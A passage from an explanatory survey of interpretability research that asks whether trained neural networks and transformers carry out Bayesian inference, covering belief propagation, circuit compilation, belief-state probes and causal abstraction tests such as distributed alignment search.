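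The construction did lead to a new training method. Li and colleagues treated each hidden unit as the average of a finite number of copies, which adds randomness to its value, and used this to fine-tune trained networks. They wanted to improve calibration, so that events the network gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. On two versions of a forest cover dataset, fine-tuning with ten copies (L = 10) reduced the average calibration error from 4.2 to 2.4 percentage points on one and raised it from 4.3 to 7.7 on the other. It helped on both when the original networks had trained for ten times as long. On artificial data from Bayesian networks, it improved calibration when the Bayesian networks' weights were small and worsened it when they were large.

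The exact proof is for sigmoid units. Li and colleagues extend it to ReLUs by treating each one as a combination of infinitely many sigmoid units, and they leave most other kinds of unit for future work. Current language models typically use smoother or gated variants of the ReLU. They also use attention, which computes new weights for each text, whereas the proof assumes fixed weights.

### Attention and belief propagation

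Transformers may allow a different translation, because their alternating layers resemble the two steps of belief propagation. Attention resembles collecting messages, and the feed-forward layers resemble using those messages to update probabilities.

A sigmoid unit can compute one step of belief propagation exactly. In the wet pavement example, the prior odds of rain are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The message from the wet pavement multiplies these odds by 0.927/0.24, or about 3.86, which gives odds of 0.97 and a probability of 0.49. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds are −1.386 + 1.351 = −0.035. The sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability, and σ(−0.035) is 0.49. A sigmoid unit that receives −1.386 and 1.351 as inputs, with weights of 1 and no bias, therefore computes the posterior probability of rain.

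An engineer could in principle write the whole belief propagation algorithm into a transformer by hand. The engineer would naturally start with a factor graph, which links variables to the functions (factors) whose product gives their joint probability. The pavement's factor graph has a node for each variable and a node for each probability table. Each node would get one token, whose vector would hold the node's current messages, its table if it has one, and identification numbers for the node and its neighbours. Attention heads would use these numbers to find the neighbours and copy their messages, and the feed-forward layers would do the arithmetic. Each round of messages would take a fixed number of layers. On a tree, after enough rounds for messages to cross the graph, the posteriors would be exact except for errors in the layers' arithmetic. On a graph with loops, the transformer would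 have the same problems as belief propagation, such as the oscillation on QMR-DT.

Adding log-odds is the easy part. The factor of 3.86 came from averaging over the sprinkler's two states, which adding log-odds cannot do, so the feed-forward layers would have to compute or approximate that average. The tokens would also have to keep a separate message for each neighbour, because a node's message leaves out whatever the recipient sent it. If a node sent its overall belief instead, the rain node could receive its own prior back as if it were new evidence.

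The engineer would understand this transformer because they decided what every token stands for. Its existence would show that the architecture can run belief propagation. Researchers would still have to measure trained networks to find out whether training produces anything similar.

Fu (2026), in *Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models*, works in the other direction and tries to derive ordinary attention from belief propagation. Fu assumes that every token comes from a hidden variable and that these variables influence each other in pairs. The derivation uses max-product belief propagation, which looks for the most probable states instead of adding up probabilities. Each position stores only the value at which its belief is highest.

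A node's belief is the product of its incoming messages, so the log of the belief is a sum of log messages. Fu approximates each log message around its peak with a second-order Taylor expansion, which means replacing it with a parabola (or its equivalent in many dimensions). The sum of several parabolas is another parabola, whose peak is a weighted average of the original peaks. Sharper parabolas get more weight. For example, if one message peaks at 2 and another peaks at 6 but is only a third as sharp, the combined peak is at (3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/4 = 3. Fu also assumes that each message is equally sharp in every direction, so that a single number aᵢⱼ can describe the sharpness of the message from position j to position i. The new value at position i is then

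zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ / Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

where vⱼ is the peak of the message from j. Attention has the same form. A transformer computes a vector called a query for position i and one called a key for position j, sets aᵢⱼ to the exponential of their dot product, and takes a weighted average of further vectors called values.

However, every weighted average with positive weights has this form. A student's average mark, for example, is the peak of a sum of parabolas, one for each exam. The form alone therefore doesn't show that a trained transformer runs belief propagation. To show that, someone would have to find that its attention weights match the sharpness of messages in some probabilistic model of the text. Fu assumes this match rather than deriving it from training. The derivation also drops the rule against sending evidence back to its source, because it computes position j's message to position i from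 j's overall belief, which includes anything j previously received from i.

Fu also proposes reading the sequence of layers in terms of expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden variables and re-estimating a model's parameters. On this reading, each layer updates the hidden variables, and the next layer's weights are the improved parameters. But expectation-maximisation calculates the improved parameters from its data, while a transformer's weights are fixed before it receives the text. Fu recognises that the parameters should depend on the input and uses this idea to motivate designs in which they do. Attention partly fits the reading, since attention weights depend on the text.

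As evidence, Fu took the final word vectors from several transformers, including RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and repeatedly merged the most similar ones. Words that form a phrase, such as "cleaned up", usually merged at once. Fu takes this as a sign that the models treat the phrase as having a single hidden source. But the words would also merge if a model gave related words similar vectors without using messages or beliefs. A better test would compare the vectors with the messages that belief propagation would send on a known graph.

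### Theorems that hold for every set of weights

One can go further and turn every transformer into a factor graph by definition, calling each position in the text a variable, the attention weights the connections between variables, and whatever the feed-forward layer computes a factor. If "one round of message passing" then means whatever a layer does on this graph, every transformer passes messages on a graph, whatever its weights. A computer could check the proof quickly because the two sides of the equation are the same calculation under different names, but the check would not show that the names were appropriate.

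Such a theorem holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so it can't show what a transformer has learned. The graph would not help a reader much either, because its variables are positions in a text, such as "the ninth token", rather than propositions about the world, and its connections change with every new text.

Adding assumptions doesn't necessarily help. A mathematician could assume that each layer updates its values by Bayes' rule and prove that the final values are posteriors, but this would leave open whether trained layers update this way. Correct outputs alone can't establish what happens inside either, since the rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe changes a transformer's internal numbers but not its outputs.

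An informative claim about a trained network should be false for most other settings of its weights. One example is "The vector after the tenth layer encodes the probability that it rained", which a researcher can test and may find false. General equivalences can still be a source of methods and hypotheses, as one was for Li and colleagues' fine-tuning. We can also learn a lot about one network from a translation that works for all weights, if it makes questions about that network easier to answer.

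### Compiling small networks into circuits

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, has built translations that do this. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, consider networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose units use a step function, so that each unit outputs 1 if its total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Such a unit computes a logical formula. One of their examples has three inputs and outputs 1 when

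1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

When C is 0, either A or B is enough to reach the threshold, but when C is 1, both are needed. The unit is therefore equivalent to "(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)" for all eight possible inputs.

The method converts every unit into a formula of this kind, connects the formulas in the same way as the units, and then reorganises the whole into a circuit in which the inputs to an AND never share a variable and no two inputs to an OR are ever true together. A program can then count the inputs for which the output is 1 by multiplying the counts at each AND and adding them at each OR. In the example, the case where C is 0 contributes three combinations and the case where C is 1 contributes one, so the unit outputs 1 for four of the eight inputs. A is 1 in three of those four, so if all inputs are equally likely, the posterior probability that A was 1,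 given that the unit output 1, is 0.75. Once the circuit exists, a program can compute such posteriors in time proportional to the circuit's size.

In 2003, Chan and Darwiche designed the algorithm that converts single units. They built it for naive Bayes classifiers, which are Bayesian networks with a single cause and work like one-layer linear models. A step unit is also a one-layer linear model, so the algorithm works on it too. This is one of the clearest examples of a Bayesian network method that also works on neural networks.

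Shi and colleagues tried the approach on 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white images of handwritten digits. They trained a small network with sigmoid units to tell 0 from 1, replaced the sigmoids with step functions, and compiled the result into a circuit. The network was 98.74% accurate, and its circuit had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections. A circuit of that size is too large to read in practice, but a program can query it and get exact answers covering all 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

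For one image of a 0, the researchers found that three white pixels were enough to guarantee the network's output. As long as those three stay white, the network will output 0 whatever the values of the other 253. The researchers then filled in the other pixels to draw something that looks like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of pixels that guarantees an output is very hard for multilayer networks in general. Compilation does not avoid this difficulty, since building the circuit can take exponential time, but it was feasible for this network.

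Shi and colleagues also used the circuits to compare two networks of the same design, trained from different random weights to tell 1 from 2. They calculated how many pixels would have to be flipped to change a network's classification, and found a difference between the two that accuracy had largely hidden.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
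| Nodes in the circuit | 1,298 | 203 |
| Flips needed, average over all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Flips needed, average over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Flips needed for the most robust image | 27 | 13 |

The averages over all possible images exaggerate the practical difference, because nearly all of those images look like random noise. On real digits the first network is still clearly more robust. Flipping a single pixel changed the second network's answer for some of them.

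These answers are all about pixels. The circuit's internal nodes have no names, and compiling the network doesn't give them any. Shi and colleagues concluded that the network had found sets of pixels that happen to separate the training images, and had not learned the conceptual difference between a 0 and a 1.

Size is the main obstacle. Converting even a single unit is NP-hard, and for a unit with 256 inputs the exact algorithm's worst-case time is on the order of 2¹²⁸. The digit networks could be converted partly because each unit in their first layer received only nine pixels. Shi and colleagues also developed a faster method that rounds the weights. With a single unit that received all 256 pixels, one digit of precision gave an accuracy of about 97.8% and two digits gave 98.6%. At five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. Earlier work had handled only dozens of inputs, and *Logic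 for Explainable AI* (2023), an overview of the field, reports that the newer technique has handled networks with hundreds. Language models have units with thousands of inputs, which are not restricted to 0 and 1.

### Translating in the other direction

An engineer can also start with a readable model and produce a neural network. *Using Deep Neural Network Approximate Bayesian Network* (Jia, Zhou and Li, 2018) describes a neural network trained to answer queries about ALARM, the intensive-care Bayesian network. An exact algorithm calculated the posteriors for 5,000 random sets of observations, and a neural network with four hidden layers learned to reproduce them. On new observations, 99.97% of its probabilities were within 0.1 of the correct value. The neural network took about a thousandth of a second per query, while a standard sampling method took more than three seconds and was less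 accurate. On a Bayesian network with only eight variables, sampling was still slower but more accurate.

The translation makes inference fast but the model harder to read. Each of ALARM's 509 parameters is a probability that a doctor could in principle dispute, while none of the neural network's 50,750 parameters has a known meaning. Jia and colleagues also need exact answers to train on, so their method can't help with Bayesian networks on which exact inference is infeasible. They also have to train a new neural network for each new Bayesian network.

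A more recent project, *Sutra* (Leonhart, 2026), aims to keep the readable model and the neural network consistent with each other. *Sutra* describes a programming language whose programs compile into neural networks. An engineer can write if-then rules in the language and train the resulting network by gradient descent. In one test, a set of rules for sorting items into five classes started at 18.7% accuracy, about chance, and reached 100% after training in all three runs. Training left the rules unchanged and adjusted the vectors with which they compare their inputs, so reading the rules does not reveal what the network learned.

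In a second version, training also adjusted a single number that controls how strongly the comparisons count. Leonhart wrote the trained value back into the program's text and recompiled it, and the new network's output scores matched the trained one's to within about 0.0000002. Leonhart describes the trained model as "legible, recompilable code". Anyone can confirm the match by running both networks, without trusting the names in the program, which avoids part of Wentworth's complaint about labels. The names can still mislead, because Sutra's AND operation agrees with ordinary three-valued logic when its inputs are 1 (true), 0 (unknown) or −1 (false), but can differ for values in between. Given 0.5 and 0, the usual rule of taking the smaller value gives 0, but Sutra's AND gives 0.125.

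The round trip worked because Leonhart had written the program first and training changed one number in it. An ordinary trained network has no original program, so a decompiler would have to find one. Anyone can produce an exact program by listing all of the network's multiplications and additions with the weights written in, but it would be as long as the network and just as hard to read. A useful decompiler would have to find a much shorter program, or one made of parts that people recognise. Leonhart's experiments do not test whether ordinary networks have such a program.

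## Evidence that trained transformers track probabilities over hidden states

Researchers who test whether trained transformers carry out Bayesian inference need data for which they can calculate the correct posterior. Most use hidden Markov models.

### Tracking a hidden state by hand

A hidden Markov model produces a sequence of tokens from a state that the observer never sees. At each step the current state emits a token at random, and then the state may change. As a Bayesian network, the model is a chain of hidden variables, one per step, each with an arrow to the next variable and an arrow to its own token.

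Suppose there are two states, A and B, and that each persists with probability 0.9 from one step to the next. A emits "1" with probability 0.8 and B does so with probability 0.3. Otherwise they emit "0". An observer who knows these numbers can keep a running posterior over the current state, called the belief state. Updating it is called filtering:

new belief in s ∝ P(token | s) · Σ P(s | s′) · old belief in s′

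where the sum runs over the possible previous states s′, and the results are rescaled to add up to one.

If A and B are equally likely at the start, a first "1" gives A a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and B a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the probability of A is 0.40/0.55, or 0.73. The state may then switch, which lowers the probability that the next state is A to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.68. A second "1" would raise it to 0.85, while a "0" would lower it to 0.38. This calculation is belief propagation run forwards along the chain, and it is exact because the graph is a tree.

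The order of the tokens matters because the latest token is the best evidence about the current state. A "1" followed by a "0" gives state A a probability of 0.38, while a "0" followed by a "1" gives it 0.51. Older evidence counts for less as more tokens arrive. If one observer starts out certain of A and another certain of B, and both then see 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, they end up giving A probabilities of 0.30 and 0.21.

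### Looking for the belief state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) were the first to look for belief states, meaning probabilities over the hidden states given the tokens so far, inside a transformer, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state, and the points for all possible token sequences form a fractal. They trained a small transformer to predict the next token, then fitted a linear probe (a linear regression from the 64 numbers in the residual stream to the exact belief state). The probe's outputs closely reproduced the fractal.

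A flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. It emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the probe mapped everything to the middle of the triangle.

A result like this could arise merely because the probe recovers the belief from the next-token prediction, which the transformer is trained to output anyway. This is possible in the two-state example, where the probability that the next token is "1" equals 0.3 plus half the probability that the next state is A. Mess3 has much the same weakness, so the researchers also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ. Each of the two random bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but expectations about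 later tokens depend on which of the two comes next.

This process has 36 distinct belief states. The distances between them explained 95% of the variation in the distances between the points the probe recovered, while the distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. The transformer had therefore kept information it would need only for later tokens. No single layer contained the whole belief state, so the probe worked only on all the layers together.

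Shai and colleagues point out that they did not test whether the transformer uses the belief state to carry out Bayesian updates. In a later paper from the same group, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues examined the intermediate steps. In a transformer trained on Mess3, the activations after the attention layer form a different fractal from the correct one, which appears only in the final layer's output. Attention builds the first fractal by adding up three vectors, with less weight on older tokens. The transformer thus computes the correct belief differently from the update formula above.

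The experimenters also had to supply the variable to look for. They could calculate the exact belief state only because they had chosen the process. Infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect transformers to represent beliefs over the states of the smallest one. But if a linear probe can read the probability of each state, another can read any weighted sum of those probabilities, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network itself divides the world into A and B. The anonymous variable H posed the same problem in a different kind of model.

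### Processes with several parts

Most things worth modelling have many parts, and the number of dimensions in a joint belief state grows exponentially with the number of parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with three hidden dimensions. The transformer received one of 432 possible tokens at each step, with no indication that the token encoded five separate outputs. A joint belief varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10.

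After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream, while the joint representation would have needed 135. Each part had its own subspace of about two dimensions, nearly at right angles to the others. The result also held when each process depended on the ones before it in a chain, and the theory covers any directed acyclic graph of dependencies. Training had thus produced a representation that was compact in something like the way a Bayesian network is.

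The transformers also favoured this arrangement when it was slightly wrong. Another experiment replaced some tokens with random ones, which links the beliefs about the parts. If one part of a token looks out of place, the whole token is probably noise, so an ideal observer should also discount what it suggests about the other parts. Separate beliefs can't represent this link. At every noise level tested, the transformers still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and later spread into more only if the noise was heavy enough.

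The researchers found the subspaces by varying one process while holding the other four fixed. They could do this only because they knew what the five processes were, and they write that finding such subspaces without this knowledge will require new tools.

### Tasks with exact answers

Another approach is to first check whether the network's output probabilities are right, without looking inside it. There is good reason to expect them to be, because the usual training loss is lowest when the network's prediction equals the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A perfectly trained network would therefore give Bayesian answers whatever its architecture, but real networks may fall short.

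*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compares the uncertainty in a transformer's answers with the correct uncertainty, in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). In one task, every sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states and began with a description of that model's probabilities, so memorising past sequences did not help. At the training length of 20 steps, a transformer with 2.7 million parameters was off by 0.000075 bits on average. At 50 steps, it was off by 0.029 bits. A network of the same size without attention was off by about 0.4 bits at both lengths.

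Close agreement at the training length does not guarantee that a network has learned a general method. A transformer retrained without attention in its top two layers was off by only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps, but by 1.79 bits at 50. Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent network, can also track these probabilities. In a comparison of models of broadly similar size, it was off by 0.024 bits and the transformer by 0.049.

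*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) made the task harder by also hiding which kind of rule generated the data. A sequence might show pairs from a rotation of the numbers 0 to 15, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps around, or from an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. If the two kinds of rule are equally likely at first, a second pair that fits the same rotation as the first raises the probability of a rotation from 0.5 to 0.94, because an arbitrary mapping would produce that pair only one time in 15.

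The small transformers did very well on some rules and failed on others. The table shows the average error in bits.

| Rule to distinguish from an arbitrary mapping | Each symbol keeps its meaning | Symbols change meaning in every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiply by a constant | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Swap numbers in pairs | 0.011 | 0.009 |

The transformer can recognise swapped pairs just by detecting that an earlier output has reappeared as an input, which attention does easily. The other two rules require arithmetic. When the symbols changed meaning, transformers failed to recognise rotations even with 316 million parameters, 112 times as many as the original model. They also failed on rules that multiply by one constant and add another, even when the symbols kept their meanings. Correct Bayesian answers on one task are therefore weak evidence that a transformer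 will give correct answers on a task that needs a different calculation.

### Hidden states in text and in cards

These results do not carry over directly to ordinary language, where nobody knows the hidden process or can calculate the correct posterior. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that a full belief state for language would not fit in the residual stream, so a language model would have to compress it.

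Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden variable to ordinary-looking text. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote the text, Jerpelea added one of eight vectors to its residual stream at every token. The active vector was the hidden state. At each token, it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of this text. An ideal observer who knows the ring and the exact word probabilities for each state can correctly identify the current state 76% of the time.

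A linear probe on the new transformer recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49, and its top guess was the true state 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. But a probe on a control transformer did nearly as well, with an R² of 0.41 and 52% accuracy. The control's training text used the same eight vectors and the same 0.95, but the state could jump to any of the other seven instead of only to a neighbour. Most of the probe's success therefore did not depend on the ring structure.

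Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to that knowledge. This is supported by the two transformers scoring the same on tokens before the first switch in a document, where the ring gives no useful information. However, the control had learned from its own text that states tend to persist, so it may well have been accumulating evidence over time too. The comparison therefore isolates only one part of filtering, the knowledge of which state follows which.

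The new transformer also arranged the eight states themselves in a ring. The ring was clear in a plot of the average activity for each state, but some of the effect came from traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. To exclude these traces, Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch and compared all 2,520 possible orders around a ring. The true order still fitted best.

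Poker offers a more natural kind of hidden information. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a model based on GPT-2 on two million simulated hands. A linear probe identified a player's type of hand, such as a pair, about 80% of the time, and a small neural network used as a probe did so 98% of the time. The type of hand involves no uncertainty, because it follows from the player's own cards and the cards on the table. The player's chance of winning also depends on cards that others hold, and the neural probe's estimates of it had a correlation of only 0.59 with the correct values. A neural probe can also do some of the calculation itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the model than a linear probe's would be. The 0.59 correlation is compatible with the model having beliefs about the hidden cards, but it could also reflect a rough measure of hand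 strength.

### Present but unused

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 openly available language models long sequences of symbols from 75 hidden Markov models. The language models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and had not been trained for the task. They had to infer the process and its current state from the sequence alone. As the sequences grew longer, their predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knew the process from the start. In Qwen-3-1.7B, one of the 12 models, a linear probe recovered the exact belief state almost perfectly from the second layer onwards.

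To test whether the models used this information, the researchers overwrote the vector at one position with the vector from a different sequence. In Qwen's later layers, this changed the prediction to match the new belief. On a process whose state changes slowly, overwriting in the first three layers did not have this effect, although the probe scored well there. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the probe worked but overwriting had no such effect. A probe shows that a regression can recover information from a vector, but later layers may not use that information, or may gather it again from the original tokens.

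Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate filtering by weighting the last few tokens, even where a longer memory would give better predictions. This describes the models better than the exact belief state does, but a probe for the exact belief would have difficulty distinguishing the approximation from exact filtering. In the two-state example, two observers with opposite starting beliefs were within 0.09 of each other after eight tokens, so a method that ignores everything older usually gives nearly the same answer. They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single process and found this kind of window directly in its weights.

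Different kinds of hidden information can become readable at different depths. In *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 16-layer transformer on a mixture of hidden Markov models. They could identify the current hidden state in lower layers than they could identify which model it belonged to. Probing only one layer could therefore easily miss one or the other.

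### Whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires

The evidence is less favourable when researchers give language models ordinary statistical problems. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that doesn't require knowing the model's prior. Suppose a drug has helped two of the first three patients in a trial. A Bayesian who began with every success rate equally likely gives the next patient a 0.6 chance of being helped. The Bayesian then invents a result for that patient, using that probability, and predicts the one after. The prediction rises to 0.67 if the invented result is a success and falls to 0.5 if it is a failure, so on average it stays at 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. Any Bayesian who treats the order of patients as irrelevant must pass this test, because invented results add no information about the drug.

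Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' predictions stayed steady when they generated only a few results, but drifted over longer runs. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. The researchers concluded that the models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

That conclusion depends on the assumption about order. An observer who correctly filters the two-state process would fail the same test, because after one "1" the probability of another is 0.64 for the next token but approaches 0.55 for tokens far ahead. A language model may also treat its examples as a text in which order matters, as it does in most texts. This would still be a problem in a drug trial, because the model's answers would depend on the order of patients, which is irrelevant there.

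Dalal and colleagues gave the task with swapped pairs to five commercial models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' predictions became more certain with more evidence, and their implied probabilities for the two kinds of rule moved in the right direction. But the models were off by 0.55 to 1.07 bits, compared with about 0.01 for the small transformer trained on the task. The comparison is rough, because the researchers could see only the five most likely answers from some models and estimated other models' probabilities from 20 samples. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help the three models they tried it on, which were right 6% to 9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

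Training can improve this. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Sha and colleagues trained language models to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user prefers. The user's choices depend on hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The researchers trained one version of the model on the user's true choices and another on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which are sometimes wrong, especially in early rounds when the program has little evidence.

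Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the resulting models, mainly versions of Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters. The version trained on the Bayesian program agreed with that program's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. The original model's agreement rate was close to the 33% expected from guessing. This measure favours the first version, which was trained to give exactly those answers, but its mistakes were also closer to the program's ranking. When it disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. When the other version disagreed, the averages were 48% and 26%.

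Linear probes could read beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions, more accurately in the one trained on the Bayesian program, but could read almost none from the original model. Tsvilodub and colleagues also fed these beliefs into the Bayesian program to see what it would recommend. The version trained on the program did about as well as its beliefs allowed, but the version trained on true choices did worse than its own beliefs allowed, so its recommendations did not use everything it had inferred about the user. When the researchers gave this second version the other's beliefs, it matched the program's recommendations more often, but still less often than the other version did.

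## Using causal graphs to test what a network computes

Dai and colleagues had to overwrite a model's internal values to check whether the model used the belief state their probe had found. Overwriting a value is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and researchers have developed it into a general way of testing claims about what a network computes.

Researchers can read and overwrite every value in a network, so the hard part is finding a small causal model that describes it correctly. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposes writing down a candidate model, searching the network for places that might correspond to the model's variables, and testing each place by intervening on it.

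### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three digits a, b and c. A researcher suspects that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c, and that a particular group of neurons, L, holds S. The test takes three runs:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 1, 0) and save the values at L.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the values at L with the saved ones.

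If the hypothesis is right, L now holds 5 instead of 3, and the network outputs 5 + 3 = 8. Other hypotheses about L predict different outputs. Geiger and colleagues call this replacement an interchange intervention. In the small model, it amounts to do(S = 5), which cuts the arrows from a and b to S, just as turning on the sprinkler by hand cut the arrow from the season.

| What L holds | Output after the swap |
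|---|---|
| a + b | 8 |
| a only | 9 |
| b only | 5 |
| a + b + c | 5 |
| b + c | 2 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 |

Two of the hypotheses predict 5, but a second swap, with values from (4, 1, 2), distinguishes them. The output would be 5 if L holds only b and 7 if it holds the whole sum. However, no swap of all of L can show whether the network has already added a and b there, because if L held the two digits separately and a later layer added them, every output would be the same as if L held their sum.

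The general definition uses a translation τ from the network's values to those of the small model. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(network's values after setting L to v) = small model's values after setting S to τ(v)

for every input and every intervention that the translation covers. A person can then predict what a change inside the network will do by making the matching change in the small model. In the version that Geiger and colleagues use, called constructive abstraction, each variable of the small model has its own group of neurons and the groups do not overlap.

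The small model can be much sparser than the network. The neurons at L may receive connections from c, and their values may correlate with c, but S needs no arrow from c if this dependence makes no difference to the result of any swap. Causal abstraction can therefore recover something like the sparse graph of a Bayesian network from a densely connected neural network, but not the probabilities. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, leaves probability out because the neural networks it covers are deterministic.

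Real networks rarely match a small model perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the small model predicts. Even a failed match can score above 0%. If L had no effect on the network's output, that output would still be right for the 6.7% of random input pairs whose two partial sums are equal. On yes-or-no questions, a useless location can score about 50%.

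### Variables spread over many neurons

Early work looked for variables in separate groups of neurons. This fails if a network spreads each variable over neurons that it also uses for others, as superposition would lead one to expect. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

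h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Suppose a researcher thinks that h1 holds p, and tests this by running the network on the base input (0, 1) but replacing h1 with its value from the source input (1, 1). If h1 held p, p would now count as 1 and the answer would be "true". But h1 is 0.60 in the source run and h2 is 0.94 in the base run, and their sum of 1.54 is too small. Rotating h1 and h2 back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that are exactly p and q. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate instead and then undoes the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

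Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy. The method rotates the layer's values in the base and source runs, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotates back and lets the network finish. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to bring the output closer to what the small model predicts. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. For a variable that occupies a single direction a, a vector of length 1, the swap turns the base vector b into

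b + ((s − b) · a) a

where s is the source vector. This changes b only along a.

One test of distributed alignment search (DAS) used a small network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, as in (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" if only one pair matches, as in (A, B, C, C). The natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00 for this algorithm by assigning eight of the layer's 16 dimensions to each check. A search through groups of neurons reached only 0.60. For another algorithm, which stores the first object and leaves everything else for later, DAS scored about 0.5, no better than chance. These scores were measured on the data used to train the rotation, so they show that a suitable rotation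 exists but are weaker evidence of how well it works on new inputs.

Geiger and colleagues also tried to get around the problem of L holding a and b separately by training a second rotation to find individual objects inside the variable that DAS had found. In the equality network it found none, so the network seems to have computed equality by that point. They had also trained a version of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. There, DAS found what looked like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", with an IIA of 1.00. But the second rotation split this variable almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, which showed that the model had stored both words there rather than a judgement about them.

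### A language model that checks prices

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied a version of DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. They asked Alpaca to say "yes" only if a price lay between two given amounts, which it did correctly 85% of the time, and compared four algorithms that would all solve the task:

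- Check whether the price is above the lower limit, and leave the rest for later.
- Check the lower and upper limits separately, and say "yes" if the price passes both.
- Find the midpoint of the range, and compare the price's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- Store the range as a single item, and check the price against it at the end.

Suppose the range is $2 to $6 and the price is $7. Alpaca should output "no", because the price is above the upper limit. If the researchers insert the result of the upper check from a run in which the price passed that check, the second algorithm predicts that Alpaca will output "yes".

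The first two algorithms reached an IIA of 0.85 or more at the best locations, while the other two peaked at around 0.72. Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the first pair and 0.60 for the second, so the first pair beat its baseline by about 0.35 or more and the second by about 0.12. The first two algorithms don't conflict, since one describes less of the calculation than the other. The result supports the claim that a fairly large model compares the price with each limit and uses the answers. However, it concerns one narrow task, and the researchers had to think of the four algorithms themselves.

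On *MIB*, a benchmark covering four tasks and five models, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that DAS located causal variables better than the other methods they compared. They also tested features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's values as a combination of a few directions from a large learned list, and found them no better than ordinary neurons. DAS has an advantage here because the researcher specifies which variable to locate.

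### What a flexible enough map can find

DAS only allows rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible translation of a layer's values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without further limits the test becomes empty. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

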